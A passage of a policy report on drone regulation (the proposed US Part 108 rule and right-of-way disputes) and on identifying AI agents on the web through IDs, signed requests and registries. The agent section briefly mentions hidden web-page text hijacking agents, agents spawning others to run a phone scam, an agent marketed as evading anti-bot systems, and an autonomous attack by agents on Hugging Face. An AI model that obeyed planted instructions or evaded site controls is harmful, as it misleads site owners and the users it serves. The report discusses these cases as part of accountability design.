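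SkyGrid would benefit from certification, but the legal and practical arguments for it are sound. If thousands of drones depend on the same few services, an error in one service could put many flights at risk at once, and inspecting individual drones would not reveal it. CSIS therefore treats strategic deconfliction as one of several layers of protection, and wants drones to have an independent means of detecting other aircraft in case another layer fails. It also warns that the FAA will need enough inspectors and enforcement powers to oversee routine BVLOS flights.

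### Crewed aircraft outside the network

Strategic deconfliction protects drones only from other drones whose operators share their plans. It doesn't cover crewed aircraft such as crop dusters and police helicopters, whose pilots don't share their routes with the companies that provide the service to drone operators. These pilots usually can't detect the drones electronically either, because the FAA bars most drones from transmitting on ADS-B.

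The FAA plans a system in which all aircraft would share their positions electronically, and it expects the first parts to be working by about 2035. Its officials told GAO that this will require a new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. In February 2026 GAO found that the FAA had not identified the specific actions or technical milestones needed to build the system. An FAA planning document schedules work on detect and avoid from 2024 to 2030, but its four milestones all fall in 2025 and 2026. Officials said they had few resources for the task and had concentrated on the BVLOS rule and waivers.

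Several technologies could contribute, but each has unsolved problems:

- **Portable ADS-B transmitters.** These could make more crewed aircraft visible to drones at low cost, though they would not by themselves let drones reply. In 2024 the FAA tested some in cockpits and found that the signal weakened depending on where the device sat, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built. The losses could multiply.
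- **A simpler beacon.** The FAA has written a standard for a device that aircraft exempt from ADS-B could carry. No manufacturer has made one, partly because of the cost.
- **Mobile phone networks.** The Department of Transportation is studying whether these could make all aircraft electronically visible. The FAA had earlier arranged tests with network operators at six locations.
- **Direct links between aircraft.** Drone companies consider these critical for BVLOS flight, according to research that the FAA funded. The agency has no long-term plan for them and told GAO that the industry should determine its own needs.

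Letting the industry arrange direct links itself is less promising than it was for strategic deconfliction. The companies in North Texas all wanted permission to fly and all gained from sharing plans. Private pilots already have access to the airspace, and many would have to buy equipment that would mainly benefit drone companies. Some also object to being tracked. One group told GAO that pilots fear the FAA or the police could use their signals to enforce noise rules. Drone companies cannot settle these matters among themselves, so the FAA has to work out who must carry which equipment, who will pay for it and when it must be ready.

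GAO recommended that the FAA develop and begin carrying out specific actions, with clear roles for government and industry, estimated costs and technical milestones. The Department of Transportation agreed and accepted that the FAA could not manage safety and efficiency well unless drones and crewed aircraft could detect and contact one another electronically. GAO lists the recommendation as open. Congress has also required a plan by May 2027 for the future airspace system, and that plan must cover roles, costs and milestones too.

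## The proposed US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight

The FAA wants to replace waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight with a general rule, Part 108. It published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and had not issued a final version by 3 December 2026. Under the proposal, a company would receive standing permission for a type of work, such as delivering packages, with limits on its fleet and where it may fly. The proposal would also change which aircraft gives way when a drone meets a crewed aircraft at low altitude. That change has drawn the most opposition.

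### Permits and certificates

Part 108 would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load, but not drones that carry people. Drones covered by the rule could fly up to 400 feet high and at up to 87 knots (100 miles per hour), the same limits as Part 107. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, operators would have to register their take-off and landing sites beforehand and control access to them. Drones could fly over people, but not over concerts, crowded parks or other large open-air gatherings.

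Lower-risk work would need a permit, which the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the agency could issue promptly. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which the agency would grant only after a thorough review. Which approval an operation needs depends partly on how many people live below. The proposal has five population-density categories, from Category 1 for remote or unpopulated land to Category 5 for the downtowns of major cities. Category 5 covers the area within half a mile of any cell with at least 2,500 people on a national population map.

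A law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), gives the limits for each type of permit.

| Type of work | Maximum weight | Active aircraft | Highest density category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 pounds | 100 | 3 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 pounds | 10 | 1 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 pounds | 25 | 3 |
| Civic interest, under a government contract | 110 pounds | 25 | 3 |
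| Demonstration | 110 pounds | 50 | 2 |
| Training | 1,320 pounds | 10 | 1 |
| Flight testing | 1,320 pounds | No limit | 1 |
| Recreation | 55 pounds | 1 | 3 |

A farm drone could weigh 24 times as much as a delivery drone, but only where hardly anyone lives. Operators in the first four rows could apply for a certificate to exceed these limits, but the FAA would not issue certificates for the other four.

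A certificate holder would have to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. It would also have to pass validation tests and have a training programme that the FAA accepts. DroneLife expects the FAA to inspect certificate holders more often and more closely than permit holders.

### When a delivery company outgrows its permit

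Suppose a company delivers groceries in drones that weigh 30 pounds when loaded. It starts in one suburb and expands.

| Stage | Active drones | Density category | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suburb | 40 | 3 | Permit and approval of the flying area |
| Second suburb | 90 | 3 | Permit and approval of the new area |
| Third suburb | 120 | 3 | Certificate and approval of the new area |
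| City centre | 120 | 5 | Certificate, approval of the new area and equipment to detect aircraft that do not broadcast |

The third suburb is no more dangerous than the first two, but the company needs a certificate because its larger fleet exceeds 100 active drones. It would also need one if it stayed in the first suburb and switched to a 70-pound drone.

The company could put off applying by flying each drone more often. If 100 drones went from 20 deliveries a day each to 40, the daily total would rise from 2,000 to 4,000, and the people below would have twice as many flights overhead under the same permit. The FAA would at least know about the increase, because applications for area approval must state the approximate number of daily flights.

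A good safety record does not raise any of these limits. Part 108 grades flights by risk, much as Europe's SORA does, and a company with a year of safe flights faces the same cap of 100 drones as a new one. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), industry associations have asked the FAA for a simpler route into the new system for operators with proven records under BVLOS waivers. The proposal would end new BVLOS waivers under Part 107 without a clear way for existing holders to transfer.

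### From the pilot to the organisation

Under Part 107, a certificated pilot is responsible for each flight. Part 108 would make the company responsible and require it to fill two positions. An operations supervisor would oversee safety, security and training, while flight coordinators would oversee the flights and step in when necessary. Neither position would require a pilot's certificate, but both would require vetting by the Transportation Security Administration, which could include checks of watchlists, immigration status and criminal records.

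Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through a simplified interface, such as telling a drone to land, and the drone's software would do the flying. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once.

Pearl and Badgi of CSIS think that organisational responsibility better reflects how companies manage drone fleets. Many operators who fly by hand object to the move to automation. They regard a skilled pilot who can take control as a safeguard, and fear that the rule would end operations that have been safe for years. DroneXL reports that a coalition of commercial and recreational operators has proposed a separate route for low-risk BVLOS flights under manual control, modelled on the general permission for night flight. That would suit someone inspecting a power line with one drone, but would be of little use to a delivery company, which would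 struggle to employ a pilot for each of its 100 drones.

Pilots of crewed aircraft are concerned about the qualifications of drone operators' staff. AOPA (2025), the comments of the 300,000-member Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, includes a joint statement in which ten aviation groups ask the FAA to license supervisors, flight coordinators and maintenance staff, or at least to set a common training standard. The FAA's experience with the early exemptions supports this request, since it took applicants' word that they understood the conditions, and at least one applicant had not read them. Part 108 would guard against this for certificate holders, whose training programmes would need the FAA's acceptance, but less so for permit holders.

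An accident during the comment period shows why the organisation's procedures matter. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones, each weighing more than 50 pounds, flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Nobody was hurt. AOPA told the FAA that the crashes seemed to indicate a systemic problem. According to AOPA, Amazon said it had found no fault with the drones or their supporting technology, and it resumed deliveries two days later with extra checks for moving obstacles such as cranes. If Amazon is right, the weakness was probably in how it checked its routes, and testing an individual pilot would not have revealed it.

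### Accepting drones against industry standards

Drones under Part 108 would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Industry bodies would write technical standards, and the FAA would decide whether to accept them. A manufacturer would then test its drone against the standards, set operating limits for it and submit a declaration of compliance. It would have to keep its test results, a record of design changes and safety data from drones in service.

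The FAA already relies on manufacturers' declarations for Remote ID. Part 108 would extend this method to drones as heavy as the smallest typical light aeroplanes. In Europe, EASA is more cautious and verifies the design itself once a flight reaches SAIL IV. The FAA's approach should be quicker, but its safety depends more on how demanding the standards are and on whether anyone checks the declarations.

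A drone would also have to come from the United States or a country that has a bilateral airworthiness agreement with the United States. No such agreement yet covers uncrewed aircraft, according to DLA Piper, so this would exclude the vast majority of drones now in use, including those made by the Chinese company DJI. Police and fire services that own such drones have objected. Critics quoted by CSIS call the condition a backdoor ban. The condition may serve national security, but it would exclude a foreign drone that met every safety standard.

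### What operators would have to report

Operators would keep a record of each flight, including its purpose, its path and the staff assigned to it. They would have to report to the FAA:

- how many hours each drone has flown, with details that identify the drone;
- landings that were unplanned or made as a precaution, lost radio links, loss of control, and faults that send a drone somewhere it has no permission to fly;
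- failures of an automated data service, such as strategic deconfliction;
- security breaches that cause loss of control, and unauthorised access to facilities, networks or data;
- any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage.

Flight hours are the most useful addition because they would let the FAA compare failure rates, which it could not do with the flight totals from the BEYOND programme. If one model lost control six times in 20,000 hours and another six times in 200,000, the first would have ten times the failure rate.

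The FAA's summary does not list near misses with crewed aircraft, which would be more informative than collisions because collisions are rare. The ten aviation groups also asked the agency to publish the data on drone flights and incidents it used to write the proposal.

### Who gives way

At present, small drones under Part 107 must give way to all other aircraft. Under Part 108, drones would have what the FAA calls "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft". A drone would have to yield only if the crewed aircraft was:

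- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved electronic conspicuity device, a portable, low-power alternative;
- in Class B or C airspace;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- flying over a Category 5 area.

The detect-and-avoid requirements follow a similar pattern. Every drone would have to detect crewed aircraft that broadcast their positions. Only drones in Class B or C airspace or over Category 5 areas would also have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast.

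Under the proposed rule, a crop duster pilot flying without ADS-B Out in Class G airspace would have to yield to an approaching delivery drone. The drone might be unable to detect the crop duster. The pilot would have no electronic warning of the drone either, since drones still would not transmit ADS-B data, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted by General Aviation News. Avoiding a collision would therefore depend on the pilot seeing the drone in time.

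Under the present rules, a crewed aircraft has priority over drones whether or not it broadcasts its position. Under the proposed Part 108, it would keep that priority across most low-altitude airspace only if it broadcast with an approved transmitter. Pilots who had flown lawfully for decades without one would lose priority to drones. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost and burden. The right-of-way rule would still pressure pilots to buy the equipment.

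AOPA reads the FAA's explanation of the proposal as giving drones priority over all crewed aircraft, even those that broadcast their position, in "shielded areas" near power lines and other structures. The FAA assumes that few crewed aircraft fly there. The aviation groups reply that crewed aircraft regularly and safely work within 50 feet of infrastructure.

### The pilots' objections

The National Agricultural Aviation Association warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA makes a more detailed case, starting with manoeuvrability. Existing right-of-way rules generally favour the less manoeuvrable aircraft, so aeroplanes yield to balloons. Many drones can stop and hover or change direction abruptly, so giving them priority over less agile aircraft would reverse that principle.

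AOPA also cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled whether pilots of crewed aircraft flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots could see small drones. The chance of spotting the drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones similar to popular hobby models. Larger delivery drones may be easier to see, but the study provides no evidence that pilots could reliably yield to them.

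The FAA proposed requiring stronger detection in Class B and C airspace on the grounds that low-altitude crewed traffic is most concentrated there. AOPA points out that nearly all aircraft in that airspace must already broadcast their positions. Crop dusters, seaplanes, balloons and ultralights are more common in Classes D, E and G, where aircraft generally don't have to. The proposal would therefore require the best detection equipment where drones are least likely to need it. This is AOPA's most convincing argument, and it holds even if Class B and C airspace has more traffic overall.

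Cost is another objection. At least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system and so cannot carry ADS-B Out. AOPA wants drone operators, as the newcomers, to pay for avoiding these aircraft. It notes that operators of crewed aircraft have had to buy expensive equipment in the past and that they pay taxes and fees into the federal Aviation Trust Fund, while drone operators do not.

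AOPA does not object to portable transmitters themselves. Pilots of gliders, balloons and ultralights have been asking for them for years, so the devices may eventually suit many of the 17,000 aircraft. AOPA wants the FAA to approve them quickly and subsidise them, as it did with ADS-B Out before that became mandatory in much controlled airspace in 2020. It also wants every drone to carry its own ADS-B receiver, because the portable devices would signal directly to other aircraft and a drone that relied on data from ground stations would miss their signals.

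The dispute predates the proposal. In 2021, the FAA convened an advisory committee that included Amazon and Wing. The committee recommended giving drones the right of way over crewed aircraft without an electronic transmitter, and over all crewed aircraft in shielded areas. AOPA and other groups representing crewed aviation declined to endorse the report in 2022, citing safety concerns. In its 2025 comments, AOPA also complained that all the committee's industry leaders came from the drone industry. In its proposal, the FAA kept the committee's main idea but added the exceptions for airports, Class B and C airspace, and dense cities.

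### The drone industry's reply

Drone companies answered that they cannot avoid aircraft they cannot detect. Some manufacturers told the FAA that detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position was an unrealistic technical burden, even in the limited areas where the rule would require it. Other commenters said the equipment was prohibitively expensive and its safety value unproven. Many wanted more crewed aircraft to broadcast their position, and some thought requiring this at low altitude was the only workable protection against collisions.

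The industry's technical objection is overstated, because the FAA has already approved cameras, microphones and ground radar for particular operators, though each has limitations. The industry is right that a radio signal is easier to detect than a small aircraft against trees or hills, and that one transmitter would make an aircraft visible to every properly equipped drone nearby. But broadcasting fails when a transmitter breaks or terrain blocks the signal, so drones would still need another way to detect aircraft.

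A more basic flaw in the FAA's compromise is that it would require pilots to yield to drones they probably cannot see, while allowing those drones to fly without equipment that could detect the pilots' aircraft. A right-of-way rule prevents a collision only if whoever must yield can detect the other aircraft. The proposed rule would therefore do little to prevent collisions, though it might settle who was at fault afterward.

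More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments that the FAA counted discussed right of way. FAA (2025), the official record of the proposal, lists 1,025,014 comments, probably because that total includes bulk submissions. In January 2026 the agency held two listening sessions with drone manufacturers and industry associations, then reopened comments for two weeks on right of way and electronic conspicuity. It asked whether suitable portable devices already existed, how soon they could reach the US market, whether they could warn pilots of a malfunction and whether they could keep users anonymous. The right of way would depend on these devices, and AOPA had already asked the FAA not to put such a rule into effect before they were available.

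### People below and aircraft above

Population density determines how many people a falling drone might hit. Under Part 108, it would also help determine which drones must detect non-cooperative traffic and who gives way. Pearl and Badgi object that the risk of a midair collision is separate from the risk to people on the ground. Some sparsely populated areas have frequent low-altitude flights, so tying detection to population could leave crewed aircraft there unprotected. It could also require unnecessary equipment in densely populated areas with few such flights.

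Farmland, for example, falls into the lower density categories because few people live there, but crop dusters fly low over it and may not broadcast their position. SORA avoids this problem by grading ground risk and air risk separately before combining them. Pearl and Badgi would require drones to detect non-cooperative aircraft wherever there is a meaningful risk of meeting one, but would let operators choose the technology. They also want a long-term plan for more crewed aircraft to broadcast.

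AOPA also points out that density categories do not follow landmarks a pilot can recognise from the air, so the right of way could change in mid-flight without the pilot knowing. It asks why the right-of-way rule changes at Category 5, when delivery drones with permits could fly only up to Category 3.

Drone operators also object that the density categories make too little allowance for safety precautions, according to comments summarised by DLA Piper. A fenced mine or building site may be close to many homes, but access controls, geofencing and parachutes can greatly reduce the danger to people. News organisations object that the proposal would class their work as aerial surveying and keep them out of dense cities. A certificate would allow surveying in Category 4 areas, so DroneXL goes too far in calling this an effective ban on BVLOS journalism there, but few local newsrooms could easily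 afford the safety management system that a certificate would require.

### Approval of each flying area

Both permit and certificate holders would need the FAA's approval for each area where they wanted to fly. They would have to identify the area's boundaries and the sites for take-off, landing and loading, and show that the area had adequate communications coverage. They would also need procedures for a lost radio link.

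The Drone Service Providers Alliance and other operators argue that this "effectively becomes another waiver system". They prefer objective criteria that operators could apply themselves. The comparison is partly fair. A company expanding from town to town would have to wait for the FAA at every step, and slow decisions were one of the main complaints about waivers. But an operator would no longer have to justify its aircraft and methods from scratch each time, and an approved area could be large. The Choctaw Nation's existing BVLOS waiver, for example, covers 377 square miles.

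Some local review makes sense because terrain, radio coverage and crewed traffic vary. The FAA could do more of it in advance, as it did for LAANC, by publishing maps of where standard conditions are enough and keeping individual review for other areas. The agency would need better information about low-altitude crewed flights than population maps provide.

### Missed deadlines

The FAA Reauthorization Act became law in May 2024 and gave the FAA four months to propose a rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The agency took almost 15 months. In June 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that also set a deadline for the final rule. Published accounts disagree on the date, but the FAA missed the deadline on either date. DroneXL gives 1 February 2026, which is 240 days after the order, while DLA Piper counts the 240 days from the proposal and gives 2 April.

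The Act separately requires a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, which means by 7 December 2026. The FAA sent a draft to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July. Ryan reported that the office was still reviewing it on 3 December.

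## Identifying AI agents on the web

Under Part 108, the FAA would know who holds each permit and roughly how many flights the holder makes. A site owner often does not know which company runs a visiting AI agent or whom the agent is working for. Without that information, the owner cannot tell whether the same agent has come back, and so cannot give it more freedom after months of good behaviour.

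Researchers and engineers have proposed several kinds of agent ID. One that is already in use lets an agent service (a company that runs AI agents for its users) sign the requests its agents send to websites.

### What an agent ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems something like an aircraft's tail number, which regulators can use to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incidents. An agent's ID would have an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which might include the company running the agent, safety test results, auditors' certificates and past incidents.

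An identifier could refer to a service such as ChatGPT, to a version of that service running a particular model, or to a single instance. An instance is one running copy with its own user and history, roughly equivalent to one chat session. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier with one part for the system and another for the instance. Instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one. With an instance identifier, a site owner could block the hijacked agent without blocking everyone else who uses the service.

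Software is easier to copy and change than an aircraft, so the scheme needs rules about when an identifier should change. If a user closes a session and reopens it later, the instance would keep its identifier, because its history still helps explain its behaviour. If the user asks for a different answer and continues from there, the new branch would get its own identifier, linked to the old one. A model that someone has trained further would count as a new system.

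The links matter most when agents start other agents. Suppose someone tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it starts ten more agents, hosted by different companies, to make the calls. Each gives its ID to the telephone company, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and ask the company hosting it who the user was. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators might also identify the user by tracing internet addresses, though it would take longer. The scammer could avoid being traced through IDs by using agents without them, unless the telephone company refused to connect those agents' calls.

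An agent ID is most useful where someone controls access to something the agent needs. Chan and colleagues would introduce IDs first for large payments and services for contacting people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines two kinds of information that an agent's ID could carry. One is a link to a legal person, a human or company whose identity somebody has checked, though the name is not necessarily public. The other is a certificate in which an auditor or the agent service states, for example, which tools the agent can use or how it handles sensitive data.

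Certificates can mislead. The 2025 paper describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. According to research from 2009, sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. A dishonest site has more to gain from a certificate than an honest one, and the same would be true of a dishonest agent if auditors did not check the agents' claims.

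### Why names, addresses and accounts fall short

Site owners already have several ways to tell visitors apart, but none of them reliably identifies an agent.

| What the site owner sees | What it identifies | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The name sent with a request | The browser or bot that the sender claims to be | Anyone can send any name |
| IP address | The connection that the request came from | Addresses change, and several users may share one |
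| User account | The person whose account the agent is using | It does not separate that person's agents from one another |
| API token, a code that lets software use a service | A user or device on one service | Other services cannot use it to recognise the agent |

An agent service could buy its own block of IP addresses and publish the list. But this is expensive and requires specialist knowledge, and the addresses may carry a previous owner's bad reputation. Many services instead rent computers from cloud companies, so their addresses belong to those companies. An agent service could also agree on a password with each website, which is practical for a few partners but not for the whole web.

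### How a signed request works

Meunier (2025) introduced early drafts of a better method, known as Web Bot Auth, to the IETF in May 2025. Web Bot Auth now has its own IETF working group. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. The group's current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Thibault Meunier works for the intermediary Cloudflare, and Sandor Major works for Google.

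Under the September 2026 draft, a signed request involves five steps:

1. The agent service creates a pair of cryptographic keys, as a drone would under DRIP, and publishes the public key at a web address, normally a standard location on its own domain.
2. When an agent requests a page, the service's software signs a short text. This includes the website's domain name, the address where the public key can be found, the time of signing and an expiry time. The software attaches the signature to the request, along with a list of what it covers.
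3. The site owner's server fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. An intermediary can do this on the site owner's behalf.
4. The server records the request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means that it could not get enough information to decide, for example because the agent service's key directory was offline.
5. The site owner decides what to do. It can admit, slow down, log or block requests linked to that key address.

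The site owner and the agent service need no previous contact. The service can also change its keys without losing its reputation, because site owners recognise it by the web address where it publishes its keys.

The signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. The draft requires it to cover the website's domain name but not the page or the contents of a form. Suppose an agent reads a hotel's opening hours using a signature that covers only the hotel's domain and lasts 24 hours, the longest period the draft recommends. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains that request could attach the signature to a form submission on the hotel's site. To prevent this, the agent service can also sign the page address, the type of request and a fingerprint of the form's contents. A site owner should require all three for a payment or a booking.

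### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular web address signed the covered parts of the request. That is enough to stop a stranger from simply typing in a well-known agent's name. It leaves much else open:

- **Who runs the service.** A web address is not a legal name, and its owner may be dishonest.
- **Who instructed the agent.** Every user of a service may send requests under the same key.
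- **Whether the user approved the action.** The protocol does not cover authorisation or delegation.
- **Which model or instance sent the request.** The signature identifies the service, so it does not provide the instance identifier that Chan and colleagues wanted.
- **Whether the agent is safe.** If hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, the service will sign its requests as before.

An agent may work through a browser hosted by another company. The agent and the browser can both sign a request. The two signatures show that the browser passed on something the agent had signed, but not that the agent's operator had authorised the browser company to act on the operator's behalf.

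An agent service can escape a bad reputation, and any bans, by registering a new domain. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because their protocol is for honest services that want sites to recognise them. Site owners can therefore use signed requests to decide which services to admit and to give familiar ones more access as their records improve, but signed requests are less useful for keeping services out.

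Stolen keys are also a weakness. The agent service can remove a stolen key from its directory, but each website will go on accepting the key until its stored copy of the directory expires. The protocol has no faster way to warn sites, and the sample directory in the draft lets them keep a copy for a day.

A service can add and sign other information in a request, which could include an instance identifier. But Meunier and Major advise against signing information that would let websites link a user's activity across sites, and a long-lived instance identifier could do that. A related proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public card on which an agent service would state its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The card would give site owners some of the attributes in Chan and colleagues' design, but the service writes it, so site owners would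 still have to decide whether to believe it.

### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published a stable name and a range of IP addresses that site owners could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. The company behind Browser Use advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or other parties that they were dealing with AI.

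These figures come from public documents and correspondence with companies. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests.

A commercial study by D3 Research had a similar result. CMOtech Asia reports that 95.8% of the study's 2,175 agents gave websites only a name to verify their identity, while about 90 gave something more. Both studies count agents rather than visits. A few large companies send much of the agent traffic, so if one of them started signing its requests, it could make more difference to site owners than if hundreds of small agents did.

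Meunier and Major list available software for checking signatures on Cloudflare's platform and on two widely used web servers, Apache and Caddy, though the Apache and Caddy versions follow an earlier draft. Site owners can therefore check signatures without becoming Cloudflare customers, but the list does not show how many do. The security company HUMAN has published code for signing agents' requests.

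Agent services have a weak incentive to sign their requests. Chen, Chen and Karray found that many popular sites refuse requests sent under the name of OpenAI's page fetcher. A signature might persuade some sites to admit the genuine service, but it would also make blocking more accurate for sites that want no agents. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which went to court, began partly because Perplexity's browser agent did not identify itself.

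The law does not yet ensure that people can identify the AI agents they deal with. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not necessarily which system it is or who is responsible for it.

For now, a site owner can conclude very little from a missing signature, because most web requests are unsigned, including nearly all of those that people make themselves. Remote ID avoids this problem because it is compulsory for almost every drone.

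### Making fake identities expensive

If identities are easy to get, one person could run thousands of agents that appear to have different owners and use them to write fake reviews, claim free trials or buy up concert tickets. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes to limit this by tying identities to hardware.

To get an identity at either of the two highest assurance levels, an agent would need a physical security device that its manufacturer vouches for, such as a computer's security chip or a removable security key. The registry would permanently tie each device to one identity. Someone who wanted 10,000 identities would therefore need 10,000 devices, which would cost $250,000 at $25 each, whereas 10,000 software keys cost almost nothing.

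This would help websites that count identities, such as those that allow one free trial per identity. It would not limit what one identity can do, so a site owner would still need to cap the number of requests. Agents hosted on rented cloud computers would also have trouble reaching the top levels, because these machines often have virtual security chips. Such chips may protect a key well, but a cloud company can create any number of them. These agents would get a lower level, and agents with no special hardware would get the lowest.

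The hardware requirement makes an identity costly, but it does not make anyone responsible for it. Drake designed the system for "non-human entities", and a human operator is optional. The registry would keep a permanent record that the same agent has come back, while websites, certifiers and others would judge its conduct. Because nobody could revoke an identity, the registry would be much weaker than an aviation authority, which can withdraw permission to fly.

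No IETF working group has taken up the proposal. Drake, whose company 1id.com has built a version of the system, published the latest draft as an individual on 27 October 2026.

### Pseudonyms that lead back to a person

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) begin by asking who should answer for an agent. They mention an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, but a malicious operator might hide its connection to its agents.

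One proposal for identifying AI agents came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent would register with an independent registry, which would record the person or company responsible for it and issue a pseudonym. Websites would see the pseudonym but not the name behind it. If the agent caused harm, the injured party could ask the registry to trace it. Unlike proposals to register agents as something like companies, this one would leave an existing person or company responsible.

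The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, stating which AI models it uses, how well they did in evaluations, whom the agent works for, what it may do and who gave it that authority. How much a website checked would depend on the risk. A bookshop might ignore identity altogether, a site with a fake-account problem might check that a pseudonym exists, and a company renting out AI chips might ask for proof that the agent is authorized to spend money. Similarly, people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash.

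Hadfield and colleagues recommend "pairwise" pseudonyms. In identity systems this usually means that a user has a different pseudonym at each website, so that two sites cannot combine their records to profile the user. Pairwise pseudonyms would also keep the sites from noticing that the same agent had misbehaved on both. Detecting such agents is one of the main uses Chan and colleagues see for agent IDs. The registry could link the incidents, but only if websites report them and it has the staff and the legal right to compare them.

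If a registered agent makes 500 copies of itself for a job that lasts a second, the registry's rules must also specify whether the copies share its pseudonym or need their own. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can track an agent's copies and their authority, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not settle how it would do so.

They say the scheme could begin without new laws or a new public body, because existing and proposed standards already cover most of the technical parts. That is plausible for agents whose operators want to be trusted, but less so for operators with something to hide, who will register only if they cannot get what they want otherwise. Someone would also have to make sure that the registries check who is responsible for each agent. Otherwise the registries could end up vouching for untrustworthy operators, as TRUSTe did when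 it certified websites' privacy practices.

### Surveillance

Websites could use agent IDs to track people, a risk that Chan and colleagues compared to that of cookies, the files websites already use to track visitors. An agent that runs for months could reveal a great deal about its user's preferences, even if its ID contained no name. Companies might use records of agents' activity to rank customers and unfairly deny service to some, and governments might force agent services to identify their users. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues added that attackers could use leaked records to pick out valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the sites those targets' agents visit.

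The usual reply is that an ID need not identify a person. Meunier and Major prefer keys that represent a company or a role. If a million people use the same service, its signature reveals very little about any one of them. Someone who runs a personal agent from a personal domain loses this protection, because they are the only user. People who do this to keep their data away from large companies could end up the easiest to track.

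Hadfield and colleagues propose using data escrow for pseudonyms. A neutral third party would hold sensitive information and release it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm. The protection depends on the release rules, which can change, as the FAA's did when it gave police wider access to drone owners' details. Escrow would protect very little in a country where courts do not restrain the government.

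Collecting less information would be safer. A signature from the agent service is enough for ordinary browsing, and a website that does not ask human visitors for identification has little reason to ask their agents for traceable pseudonyms. Some minor abuse would go untraced, as it already does on the web.

### Small developers

Chan and colleagues warned that if websites began to require IDs, people who run their own agents might have to switch to a large company's service or be locked out. They suggested copying Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the certificates websites need for secure connections. A similar service could issue IDs to people running their own agents.

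Signed requests already come close to this, because anyone with a domain and the right software can publish a key. Drake would also admit agents without special hardware, clearly labelled as having the lowest level of assurance.

Getting an ID is easier than earning trust, because a valid signature from an unknown address gives a site owner no reason to trust the agent. The Web Bot Auth draft provides no way for site owners to share their opinions of an agent, so a small developer would have to build a reputation site by site. Many site owners will find it simpler to admit a few famous services and refuse the rest. Where an intermediary makes that choice for thousands of sites, a small developer may need to persuade only one company, but a refusal would shut its agent out of all those sites.

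Slowing unidentified agents down instead of refusing them, as recommended in 2024, would give a new agent enough access to show how it behaves, and a site owner could raise the limit later. Without some access, an agent with no reputation could not build one.

### Who controls the names

A registry that every agent needs would be powerful. Esther Dyson, the founding chair of ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, describes a contest over one possible registry, a new .agent domain. She advises the Agent Community Foundation, which wants to run it. Owners of public-facing agents could register if they accepted duties of transparency and liability, and Dyson would also require them to carry insurance. Applications to run the domain were due in August 2026, and the foundation hopes for a decision in 2027.

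If the foundation's bid fails, the .agent domain may go to auction. Balazs Nemethi, the foundation's founder, warns that the winner would probably "control the naming layer for every AI agent on the internet". That overstates the danger for now, because agents do not need a .agent address and signed requests work from any domain. The concern would become serious if intermediaries or payment companies began to require a .agent address.

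Drake's system would be more centralised. A single organisation would keep the main registry, because with two registries the same security chip could get an identity from each. Drake's safeguards are competition among the companies that enrol agents, a backup from which another organisation could take over the registry, and a rule that nobody can revoke an identity. That rule protects agents from a hostile registry operator, but it also prevents a responsible operator from revoking the identity of an agent that does harm.

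In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose identifying agents without a central registrar. An agent's identifier would come from its own cryptographic key, and a separate signed statement would name the human responsible for the agent and limit what it may do and for how long. They argue that a central registrar is a poor fit because agents are copied and retired at machine speed, on platforms that do not trust one another.

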